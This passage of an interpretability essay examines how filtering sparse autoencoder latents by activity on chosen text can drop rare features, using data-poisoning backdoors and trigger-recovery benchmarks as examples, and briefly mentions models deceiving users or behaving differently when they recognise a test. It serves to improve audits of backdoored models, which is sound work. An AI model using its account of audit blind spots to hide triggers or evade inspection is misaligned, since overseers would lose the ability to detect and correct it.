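# Dataset-conditioned feature pruning and the risk of missing rare dangerous features

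## Sparse autoencoders, feature circuits and four ways to lose a feature

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computations a trained network performs, use SAEs to list the concepts a model represents and to trace how those concepts lead to its outputs. A dictionary can hold millions of features, so nobody studies all of them. Researchers usually run the model on a chosen body of text and keep the features that respond to it, often only those that respond most strongly. This practice, which can be called dataset-conditioned feature pruning, saves a great deal of work, but a feature that responds only to something absent from the chosen text drops out before anyone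 looks at it.

Backdoors are a concrete example of this weakness. A backdoored model behaves normally until a rare input, the trigger, switches it to some other behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed a few poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger string, then gibberish. A hundred such documents had no effect. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. The largest model's training text had 250 poisoned documents in about 260 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads), or roughly one document per billion tokens.

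Suppose a researcher now wants to explain that model and runs it on ten million tokens. Even if those tokens came at random from the poisoned training set itself, the chance of meeting the trigger would be about one in a hundred. On clean text it would be zero. The resulting explanation could be right about everything the model did on the sample and still leave out the behaviour that matters. (Souly and colleagues were studying poisoning, not interpretability, so the researcher is hypothetical. The frequencies are real.)

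### Activations, latents and the part left over

A language model turns each token into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform each token's list on its own, and both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers at any of these points are the model's activations. A single activation rarely corresponds to a single concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out the hypothesis behind sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which is that concepts correspond to directions in activation space, and that a model fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

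A feature is a concept or condition that the model represents, and a latent is an entry in an SAE's dictionary that is meant to capture a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which obscures the fact that a model can have a feature for which the SAE has no latent.

For an activation vector $x$, the SAE's encoder computes how strongly each latent fires, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the latents that did:

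$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction that latent $i$ looks for and $d_i$ the direction it writes. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a latent is silent unless its input clears a threshold. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert\Big]$$

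The left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which increases with each latent's activation and so pushes most latents to zero on most tokens. Other designs achieve sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each latent. When Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token.

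The loss is an average over training text, which already works against rare features. A latent that fires once in a billion tokens can lower the average by only a billionth of the amount it reduces the loss on that token.

Some latents fire on no token, or almost none, of a large sample. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire on any of ten million tokens. About 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Most of these are presumably failures of training. But a latent that responded perfectly to a one-in-a-billion trigger would also count as dead in about 99% of such samples, and the two cases can't be distinguished by the count alone.

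The decoder never rebuilds an activation exactly. The remainder, $\epsilon(x) = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error. The Claude dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error of published SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models on about 247,000 tokens from the Pile, a standard collection of text. From the original activation, they could linearly predict about half of the error vector and, for most SAEs, between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's size.

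They split the unexplained variance into features that the dictionary has not learned yet, other error that a linear map can predict, and nonlinear error. In the middle layers, at a fixed level of sparsity, the nonlinear part stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew, and large SAEs mostly did badly on the same tokens as small ones. So a bigger dictionary should recover some missing features, but there is little reason to expect it to eliminate the error term. It is hard to say how much of this applies to a trigger, because the figures are averages over ordinary text, and a feature that matters on one token in a billion could sit entirely in $\epsilon$ without noticeably changing any of them.

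Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review the negative results on SAEs and find that simple classifiers on the raw activations do at least as well at detecting a concept the researcher can name beforehand. They find SAEs most useful when the researcher does not know what to look for and wants a list of candidates. A hidden trigger is that sort of unknown, so it matters what the list leaves out.

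### From latents to circuits

An SAE describes activations at one point in the model and gives no account of how the model computed them. A transcoder, its close relative, has the same two-layer shape but reads the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce that layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, minimise

$$\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x)\rVert_1$$

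where $z(x)$ is the vector of latent activations and $\mathrm{TC}(x)$ the transcoder's output. The gain comes when one looks across layers. The direct contribution of an earlier latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ on the same token is

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the input, while the dot product depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every input. The original MLP can't be split this way, so an experiment on a single prompt might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates a later latent without showing whether English surnames also activate it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

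A feature circuit is a graph that explains one behaviour through latents and their influences on one another. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) start from a dataset $D$ and a metric $m$ that measures the behaviour, such as how much more probability the model assigns to "are" than to "is" after a given subject. They estimate how much each latent affects $m$, average over $D$, and keep the latents whose average effect exceeds a threshold. They also include the reconstruction errors as nodes, so the graph shows what the latents leave unexplained.

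Such studies mainly use three operations. Ablation sets a latent's activation to zero and lets the rest of the model run, and the resulting change in $m$ is the latent's effect. Steering adds a multiple of the latent's direction $d_i$ to the activations to see whether the behaviour appears. Attribution estimates the effect of ablation by multiplying the latent's activation by the slope of the metric, $f_i(x)\cdot \partial m/\partial f_i$. It covers all latents in a couple of passes through the model, whereas ablation needs one pass per latent. In the case studies of Templeton and colleagues, attribution and ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8.

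If a latent doesn't fire on an input, ablation and attribution both score it exactly zero, because ablation only sets a zero activation to zero and attribution multiplies by $f_i(x)=0$. On ordinary text, a latent that fires only after a trigger phrase and turns the whole output to gibberish therefore scores the same as a latent that does nothing. Steering can expose such a latent because it adds the latent's direction whether or not the latent fires, but someone must first pick that latent out of millions. The steering strength usually comes from data as well. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies harmless backdoors in which a fixed Latin phrase makes a model continue English prompts in French or German. It scales the steering by the latent's largest activation on prompts without the trigger.

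### Where the text comes in

An analysis of this kind uses text at five points, and the text can differ from one to the next. The SAE training data determine which latents exist. The analysis dataset determines which latents pass the activity filter, and it usually also determines how the survivors are ranked for the cap, the limit on how many a researcher keeps. The researcher then scores the latents' effects on a set of prompts and labels each latent by searching a corpus for texts that activate it.

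The filter and the cap together make a selection rule. Write $a_i(t)$ for the activation of latent $i$ on token $t$. The filter keeps the latents whose maximum on $D$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$,

$$A(D) = \{\, i : \max_{t \in D} a_i(t) > \tau \,\}$$

and the cap keeps the $K$ members of $A(D)$ with the highest score $s_i(D)$:

$$S(D) = \operatorname{top}_K \{\, i \in A(D) \text{ by } s_i(D) \,\}$$

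The score may be a latent's activation or its estimated effect on a metric. Marks and colleagues use a threshold on the effect instead of a fixed $K$. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, keep a latent if it is among the five most active of the 16,384 in its layer at any token of the prompt. They then discard latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, because those are too general to interpret.

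The score used to rank latents can substantially change which ones are kept. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Of the ten latents whose ablation affected the answer most, only three were among the ten most active, while eight were among the ten with the highest attribution. The latent for the Los Angeles Lakers, his team, ranked 70th by activation, and the one for California ranked 97th. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that keeping only the most active latents can discard those that represent steps in the reasoning.

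If a trigger latent fires only on the trigger and $D$ does not contain the trigger, the latent's maximum on $D$ is zero, and it fails the filter for every $\tau \geq 0$. Raising $K$ or adding more text of the same kind does not help. If $D$ does contain the trigger, one occurrence is enough to pass the filter, because the filter uses the maximum. The cap can still remove the latent when the score is an average. Suppose one prompt in a thousand contains the trigger, and the latent shifts the metric by 5 on that prompt and by nothing on the others. Its average effect is 0.005, a tenth that of a latent that shifts the metric by 0.05 on every prompt, so it ranks lower.

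Tests of the finished circuit do not catch the omission, because they use the same kind of text as the search for the circuit. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit is fixed at its average value. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes recovered most of the performance of the small model Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for Gemma-2-2B. The test examples were held out, but they were still sentences about subject–verb agreement, so a circuit could score perfectly on them even if the model had a backdoor outside the circuit.

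### Four ways to lose a feature

An explanation can miss a feature that the model has for any of four reasons: the SAE never learned a latent for it, a filter or cap removed the latent, other latents suppressed the latent, or the latent remained but had the wrong label. It helps to distinguish these causes because they need different fixes.

Whether a dictionary learns a concept depends heavily on how often the concept appears. Templeton and colleagues checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own latents. They found that a dictionary becomes more likely than not to include a concept once the concept's frequency reaches slightly below one over the number of live latents. They estimate that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens needs about a billion live latents. Their largest dictionary had around 12 million, so the trigger in the 13-billion-parameter model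 would be about eighty times too rare. They also found latents for only about 60% of London boroughs, although the model could list all of them.

This rule is tentative because it comes from concepts that a single unambiguous word can name, and a trigger that disrupts the whole activation may be easier to learn than a rare fruit. A concept without a dedicated latent may also still be represented, since several broader latents can identify it together, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" identify New York City. Still, rare concepts can lack a latent outside language too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes SAEs for bird photographs with no latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had. Training the same SAE twice on the same data may also yield different concepts, according to *Toward Identifiable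 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), so a latent missing from one dictionary might appear in the next.

Removal by a filter or cap is in principle the easiest loss to repair, because the latent exists and the right text would bring it back. But choosing that text requires some idea of the trigger. Some filters also apply to the dictionary itself, before anyone studies a particular behaviour. For example, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, delete latents that fire on fewer than one token in a million, as "too local to be useful".

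Suppression can hide a feature even when the dataset contains the relevant text. A latent fires when the sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold. A suppressed latent receives positive input, but negative input from other active latents keeps the sum below the threshold. Its activation is zero, just like that of a latent unrelated to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found an example when they studied why models make up answers. On questions about Michael Jordan, latents for known people suppressed the "can't answer" latents, and the inactivity of those latents was part of the explanation. Their graphs show only active latents by default, so they found the suppressed ones by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". This worked because they already had a hypothesis to test.

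A latent can pass every filter and still be overlooked by a reader because its label is wrong. In the usual labelling procedure, as Peng and colleagues describe it, a language model is given texts on which the latent fires strongly and others on which it does not, and is asked what the first group has in common. If a latent responds both to a common phrase and to a trigger absent from the corpus, the label will mention only the common phrase. Templeton and colleagues took their example texts from the Pile and from Common Crawl, a scrape of the web. They warn that these include none of the chat-formatted data on which Anthropic fine-tuned the model, so they may show chat-related latents poorly. Deng and colleagues found automatic descriptions "often unreliable" even for everyday concepts. None of the groups of latents they extracted from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned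 Spain.

A label can also correctly describe what activates a latent but mislead an auditor about what the latent does. In the language-switching models, Antoun and colleagues found latents in the attention and MLP layers that fired almost perfectly on the trigger phrase, but ablating them rarely stopped the switch. If an auditor correctly labelled such a latent as the trigger detector and deleted it, the backdoor would usually still work.

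## Activity filters in published circuit studies

Some studies use activity filters that discard the rarest latents, while others discard the most common. Researchers usually chose their thresholds to get a readable account of ordinary behavior, such as tracking brackets or recalling a capital city, and the discarded latents probably mattered little for that purpose. The same thresholds look riskier if someone treats the surviving latents as an inventory of what the model can do.

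### The rules and the reasons for them

Ge and colleagues traced circuits in GPT-2 Small. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents each on a billion tokens of web text. They deleted any latent whose activation frequency was below one in a million, whose decoder vector was shorter than 0.99, or whose activation never reached 1.

Ge and colleagues had a reason for each test. Training capped the length of each direction at 1, and the sparsity penalty favours long directions because a longer direction contributes the same amount to the reconstruction with a smaller activation. A latent whose direction stayed short was therefore probably of little use. Latents that fired only weakly added little to the reconstruction, and the researchers found that these latents responded to unrelated things. The rarest latents often stood for "some specific tokens in some specific contexts", which the researchers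 considered too trivial to count as features.

That may well be true of most rare latents in GPT-2 Small, but it also describes a latent for a trigger phrase. A latent that fires less than once per million tokens can still have many examples. If Ge and colleagues counted firings over a billion tokens, a latent could fire 900 times and still fall below the threshold. After deleting latents, they retrained the decoder on the same text, which they thought might also repair some of the damage from pruning. Such a repair would make the loss of a rare latent even harder to detect from the average reconstruction error.

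Deng and colleagues filtered in the other direction, excluding latents with an activation frequency above 1%. They took this ceiling from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents and classes those below 1% as sparse and interpretable. To keep the computation manageable, they also limited each token to five latents, which leaves at most 150 in a layer on a 30-token prompt. They then linked latents in neighbouring layers whose activations had a correlation above 0.9 across the prompt's tokens, and dropped any latent without a link.

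A trigger latent could survive these rules if the prompt contained the trigger. It would fire rarely enough to stay under the ceiling, and two latents that fire only on the same single token correlate perfectly, whatever their strengths. A trigger latent with no counterpart in a neighbouring layer would still drop out. The study's prompts were about countries, translations and verbs, so this case did not arise.

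Safety research uses similar filters. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built a guardrail that blocks a prompt when certain latents fire. They ran 1,500 harmful prompts through Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and trained an SAE with 8,192 latents on the resulting activations. They called a latent dead if its mean activation across all tokens was 0.005 or less. They chose this threshold because the number of latents at each activation level fell steeply up to that point and then levelled off. This left 473 latents, about 6% of the dictionary. Of these, 339 responded mainly to stock phrases and function words, and they built the guardrail from the other 134.

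A latent with a low mean activation can still fire strongly on rare tokens. One that fired at a strength of 10 on one token in 2,000 would have a mean of exactly 0.005 and would count as dead. If the prompts averaged 40 tokens, that latent would fire in one prompt in 50, roughly the rate one would expect from a latent for one uncommon kind of attack. The best blocking rule caught 79% of the harmful test prompts and wrongly blocked 22% of the harmless ones. Every rule in the comparison used the same 134 latents, so there is no way to tell how many of the missed prompts a discarded latent would have caught.

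In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) filter latents as the first step of their analysis. To map the biological concepts in two layers of a Gemma 2 model, they ran the model on a biology textbook. A single sentence can activate thousands of latents, many of which track punctuation, formatting or general textbook prose. To be considered, a latent needed a frequency of at least 0.0005 and a total activation of at least 10 on the textbook, and could not be in the least frequent fifth of its layer. Winnicki and colleagues then favoured latents that were more typical of this book than of a history and a geology textbook, or that clustered in particular chapters. They kept the top 30,000 and used an automated judge to identify which of those represented visible biological concepts.

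They suggest that the resulting graphs could support audits of whether a model's reasoning is faithful. Such an audit could work for reasoning about biology. But if the model answered a biology question for an unrelated reason, such as recognising the question as a test, the latents for that reason would probably be missing from the graph.

### Limits in attribution-graph tools

Attribution graphs explain one prompt at a time, so their limits apply to the latents that fire on that prompt. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds the transcoder graphs of Ameisen and colleagues for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The library first selects the most likely next tokens as the outputs to explain, stopping at ten or once they account for 95% of the probability, whichever comes first. It then computes the direct influence of active latents,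 error terms and input tokens on those outputs and on one another.

The number of active latents grows in proportion to prompt length, and the table of their influences on one another grows roughly with the square of that number. The library therefore lets the user limit how many latents it traces. The current default is 7,500, according to the PyPI package description, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*. The library prunes the graph again before displaying it. By default, it keeps the nodes that together account for 80% of the influence and the edges that account for 98%, while the example in the paper used 95% for edges.

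If a prompt contains a trigger and the model reacts to it, the latents responsible should have a lot of influence and survive these cuts. The limits matter more for behaviour that is possible but unlikely on the prompt. If a model gives 96% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 3% to one that begins a harmful answer, the default graph would explain only the refusal. A user can use the library to trace any other output, or the difference between two outputs, but has to know that the other output is worth tracing.

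Prompt length is a further limit. When Neuronpedia added the model Qwen3-4B to its hosted version of the tool, it capped prompts at 64 tokens and promised to raise the cap soon, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. That is enough for a backdoor phrase but not for a long agentic task in which a model gradually finds an occasion to deceive its user. Hanna and colleagues also note that nobody yet knows how to combine graphs from many prompts into one account of how a model does a task.

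### Exclusion without a filter

A researcher who sets no threshold at all still ends up excluding silent latents, because the common scoring methods do so automatically. The basic attribution score does this, and so does a common variant that compares two inputs. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, pair each clean input $x$ with a corrupted input $x'$ that changes the right answer while altering as little as possible, for example an addition problem with different numbers. Their main score for latent $i$ is

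$$\hat e_i = \big(a_i(x') - a_i(x)\big)\cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

Here $a_i$ is the latent's activation, $L$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, and $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the two inputs, the numbers the model first uses to represent their tokens. The sum averages the slope over $m = 5$ points between the two inputs, which reduces the risk of getting a slope near zero for an important latent. If a latent's activation is the same on both inputs, averaging makes no difference because the first factor is zero.

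Li and Subramani applied this to Gemma-2-2B with one SAE for each of its 26 layers, or 425,984 latents. On any one example, only about 10,700 to 31,100 latents (2.5% to 7.3%) had a nonzero score, so they defined the size of a circuit as a percentage of those latents. To check that a circuit mattered, they compared the effect of deleting it with that of deleting a random set of the same size, drawn from latents with a nonzero score on at least one training example. This control is sensible because almost any circuit would look important next to latents that do nothing on these inputs. But latents that were silent on every training example appear in neither the circuit nor the control.

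The formula also excludes latents that fire strongly but equally on both inputs. If an addition problem and its corrupted version both begin with the same trigger phrase, the model's activations on that phrase are identical, because they don't depend on later tokens. A latent that fires only on the phrase therefore scores exactly zero. It can pass the filter only if the trigger appears in the original input but not in the corrupted one, and a researcher who builds such pairs is already testing for that trigger.

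Combining examples can also discard rare features. Li and Subramani found a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task and, for most results, counted a latent as part of the task's circuit if it appeared in at least half of those circuits. The latents varied a good deal between examples even on ordinary tasks, and this threshold excludes a latent that matters in only one example out of 1,000.

Methods without any interventions have the same blind spot. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose CircuitLasso, which looks for circuits by regression. They record the latents' activations on many inputs and then try to predict the latents at one layer from those at an earlier layer:

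$$\hat A = \arg\min_A\; \lVert Z_{\text{later}} - A^\top Z_{\text{earlier}}\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$$

Each row of $Z$ holds one latent's activations over all inputs, and a nonzero entry in $A$ is an edge of the circuit. The Lasso penalty $\lambda\lVert A\rVert_1$ adds to the loss for every nonzero coefficient, so the regression includes an edge only if it improves the prediction enough to offset the penalty.

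If an earlier latent never fires, its row in $Z_{\text{earlier}}$ is all zeros, so its coefficients cannot reduce the prediction error. They still add to the penalty, so the best value for each is zero. A later latent that never fires has a target of all zeros, which zero coefficients predict perfectly. A latent that never fires therefore has no edges in either direction. It also gets a coefficient of zero in a similar regression that links the last layer to the model's answer.

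The penalty also works against latents that fire only occasionally. Consider a simple case with one predictor. An earlier latent fires equally strongly on $s$ inputs, and on each of those a later latent rises by $\delta$ from zero. Yin and colleagues scale every predictor to the same overall length before fitting, and with that scaling the coefficient comes out as

$$\max\big(\delta\sqrt{s} - \lambda/2,\; 0\big)$$

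A latent that fires on a single input must therefore have ten times the effect of one that fires on 100 inputs to get an edge. This is usually desirable, since an association that appears once is weak evidence. But the regression cannot distinguish a chance association from a real mechanism that was active only once in the data.

The main demonstration used GPT-2 Small, with 32,768 latents per layer, on 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences. Yin and colleagues averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of a sentence before fitting. They set no fixed cap on the number of latents per layer. For the circuit they show, they instead chose four final-layer latents with clear meanings, such as words ending in "-self" and hunger or thirst, and traced their strongest connections backwards. This makes for a good illustration, but it excludes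 latents without an obvious meaning as starting points.

### How much text it takes to see a rare latent

Suppose a latent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and a researcher runs the model on $n$ tokens that are independent draws from the same distribution. The chance that the latent never fires is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

At ten or eleven tokens per sentence, the CoLA sentences would total roughly 90,000 tokens. A latent that activates on one token in a million would have a probability of $e^{-0.09}$, or about 91%, of never activating in a sample of that size. If a dictionary had 1,000 such latents, the researcher would expect to see fewer than 90 of them activate.

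For a 95% chance of seeing the latent at least once, $e^{-pn}$ must be at most 0.05, so $n$ must be about $3/p$. For a one-in-a-million latent, that is 3 million tokens. Conversely, if a latent never activates on $n$ tokens, we can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about $3/n$.

| Tokens in the sample | Chance of missing a one-in-a-million latent | Highest frequency consistent with silence (95% confidence) |
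|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 91% | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 million | 37% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 3 million | 5% | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 1 in 3.3 million |

A latent's activations tend to cluster in real text, so a sample of real text is less likely to catch a rare latent than the same number of independent tokens. A latent for a legal doctrine may fire 20 times in one judgment and then not at all for thousands of documents. If a latent fires once per million tokens on average, but in bursts of 20, the bursts come once every 20 million tokens on average. A 95% chance of catching a burst then requires about 60 million tokens, and the chance of missing the latent in 90,000 tokens rises from 91% to more than 99%. For latents like this, the number of separate documents indicates coverage better than the number of tokens.

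All these figures refer to one distribution of text. A researcher would need around 3 billion tokens of the largest model's training text to have a 95% chance of meeting one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents. On clean text $p$ is zero, so no sample is large enough.

A dataset can exclude a latent's triggers in less obvious ways than by lacking a particular phrase. Ge and colleagues used only the first 256 tokens of each document, so a latent that responds to something late in long texts would not have fired, however many documents they ran. How often a latent fires on web text is also a poor guide to how often it fires when a model is in the middle of a coding task with tools.

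Researchers can find a rare latent with far less text if they choose text likely to activate it. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 1,000 in dialogue where a character conceals a plan, and such dialogue makes up one token in 100,000 of a general sample. The latent then fires on one token in 100 million of the general sample, and a researcher needs about 300 million tokens to be reasonably sure of seeing it. About 3,000 tokens are enough in a set made up only of such dialogue, but someone has to think of concealed plans before assembling that set.

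Researchers can also start from the latent and search for text that activates it. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tests methods for doing this. The method they build on uses gradients to estimate which single-token substitutions would raise the chosen latent's activation. It tries the promising ones, keeps the best and repeats, with a penalty for text to which a language model assigns low probability. The benchmark includes 205 latents from published SAEs and ten models with backdoors. The phrase "lovely blooming flower" makes one of these models answer science questions wrongly.

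Existing methods can find activating text, but they have trouble making it both strongly activating and natural. They also need a target. In the backdoor tasks, the searcher already knows the bad behaviour and has to recover the trigger. An auditor who knows neither could in principle treat the latents that an activity filter discards as targets and search for text that activates each one. For the largest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, that would mean about 22 million targets.

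### Ranking by mean or by maximum

A latent that fires on the analysis dataset can still lose its place to a cap, and the choice of statistic can decide the matter. Suppose latent A fires at a strength of 50 on one token in 100,000, and latent B fires at 0.1 on one token in 100. Their means are

$$\bar a_A = 50 \times 0.00001 = 0.0005, \qquad \bar a_B = 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

B's mean is twice A's, but A's maximum is 500 times B's. If the cap has room for only one of them, a researcher who ranks by mean will study B's weak, common response and miss A's strong, rare one.

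The published rules give different results for this pair, though the example is only an illustration because activation scales differ between SAEs. Ge and colleagues would keep A and delete B, whose activation never reaches 1. Both latents would count as dead under Aswal and Hudelot's threshold. Winnicki and colleagues would reject A as too infrequent, but B would meet their minimum frequency. Deng and colleagues would drop B, since an activation of 0.1 is unlikely to be among the top five on any token, and would keep A only if one of their prompts activated it.

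Ranking by maximum does not remove the sampling problem. On 90,000 tokens, A has a 41% chance of never firing, which would make its maximum zero too. The maximum also depends on a single token, so one unusual activation can give a meaningless latent a high rank, and it tends to rise with sample size. Winnicki and colleagues used a compromise for the stage after their filter. They count a latent as present in a sentence if its strongest activation there exceeds a threshold based on that latent's activations across the corpus. A latent that fires on one word then counts fully, even if other latents in the sentence activate more strongly. If they had used the same measure for filtering, with no minimum frequency, more rare latents would have survived, but so would more meaningless ones.

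Averaging can also happen before any ranking. CircuitLasso averages over the tokens of a sentence, so a latent that fires at 50 on only one token of a ten-token sentence enters the regression as 5. In a 1,000-token document, it would enter as 0.05. Any method that averages over text of varying length therefore weakens brief responses most in the longest documents, where a trigger is presumably also easiest to hide.

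### What filtering buys

The most obvious reason to filter is to reduce computation. With 32,768 latents per layer, a regression between two layers has about a billion coefficients, and discarding half the latents at each layer cuts that number by three quarters. Methods based on interventions become slow with even fewer latents. Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with SHIFT, Marks and colleagues' method for finding and removing latents that a classifier should not rely on. The task was to stop a classifier from using gender to predict people's professions from their biographies. On Gemma-2-9B, SHIFT took about 908 seconds and CircuitLasso 107, with similar accuracy.

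Filtering also reduces false discoveries. Among a billion possible edges, a test with a one-in-a-million false positive rate would still produce about a thousand spurious edges. Rare latents make this worse, because a latent that fires in a single sentence correlates with everything else peculiar to that sentence. CircuitLasso had a similar problem even with fairly common latents. It connected a latent for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self", which Yin and colleagues attributed to the two concepts occurring together in the data.

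The extra latents would also be hard to label. If only one text activates a latent, the label could refer to a word in that text, its topic, its format or its position, and the data would not show which. A graph with thousands of such nodes would be very hard to use, even if one of them were the trigger.

These are good reasons when the aim is to explain a known behaviour. Whether they also apply to an audit depends on the relative harm of including spurious features and missing real ones. Yin and colleagues write that adding spurious edges is generally more of a problem in practice than missing edges. That seems right for a paper about grammar, since a false edge may become a false claim about the model. In an audit, following up a spurious latent takes some time, but missing a backdoor may lead the auditor to approve a model that has one. An auditor should therefore tolerate many more false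 alarms than the published thresholds allow, although people can examine only a limited number of latents.

No published study appears to have measured how often filters remove something important. The nearest evidence comes from InterpBench, a collection of small transformers trained to contain known circuits. Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso and two attribution methods on 16 of its synthetic models. Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors, and 75% and 72% of the attribution methods' errors. CircuitLasso missed about 30 of the 53 edges in the 16 circuits, and the better attribution method missed about 26.

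These are high miss rates for such small models, but they are only weak evidence about activity filters. The circuits connect attention heads and MLP layers, not SAE latents, and the models use the relevant components on the test inputs, so the missed edges were present in the data but the methods scored them as too weak to include. The methods would presumably miss more of a circuit that the inputs never exercised.

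A direct test would need a model with a planted trigger and an SAE with a confirmed latent for it. One could then apply each published rule to text that contains the trigger at various known frequencies, and record when the latent drops out. A latent that responds only to the trigger will always drop out on text without it, so the experiment would be most informative about the caps and about latents that also respond, more weakly, to ordinary text. Those latents might pass the filter because they respond to ordinary text, and whether anyone looked at them would then depend on the rankings.

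## Circuits that change with the dataset

Before researchers began using SAEs, they knew that an explanation can depend on the choice of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences in a dataset that activated it most. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 appeared to represent song titles. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

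Other neurons behaved the same way, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text. Two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-ten lists, compared with 14% of lists of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the lists for random directions in activation space. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the activations. Each collection occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. SAE latents are probably better than random directions, since training selects them for sparsity, but researchers usually label them in much the same way.

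Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a simplified model predicts what the original will do on new inputs. They trained small transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types. They then simplified the vectors that determine which positions the second attention layer attends to, keeping only the directions along which these vectors varied most over 1,000 training sequences. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still nearly perfect but the simplified model often disagreed with it. An activity filter could similarly discard features that matter little on the dataset used for filtering but a good deal on other inputs.

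Friedman and colleagues found a different problem with a simplification that used no data, which forced the layer to attend to a single token instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original well except on deeply nested brackets, where it did slightly better, so an explanation can make a model look more reliable than it is.

### How much of a circuit recurs

A circuit can also change from one example of a task to the next. Li and Subramani measured this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. With $C_i$ as the top-scoring 10% of units on example $i$ and $S$ as the task circuit (the units in at least half of the $C_i$), reuse was the average share of an example's circuit that $S$ covered:

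$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

When the units were whole attention heads and MLP layers, median reuse was 88.6%. When they were individual MLP neurons, it was 3.9%.

The high figure for whole components is less reassuring than it looks, because much of what recurs at that level seems to be machinery that any task needs. Ablating a task's own component circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. For neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. If a model had a backdoor, its component circuit for addition might well include the MLP layers that implement the backdoor, but an auditor would learn nothing from this.

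Li and Subramani also ran a preliminary test with SAE latents on one model, Gemma-2-2B. The last column shows how much more accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit than when they ablated other tasks' circuits, as a share of its original accuracy.

| Unit in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse across examples | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
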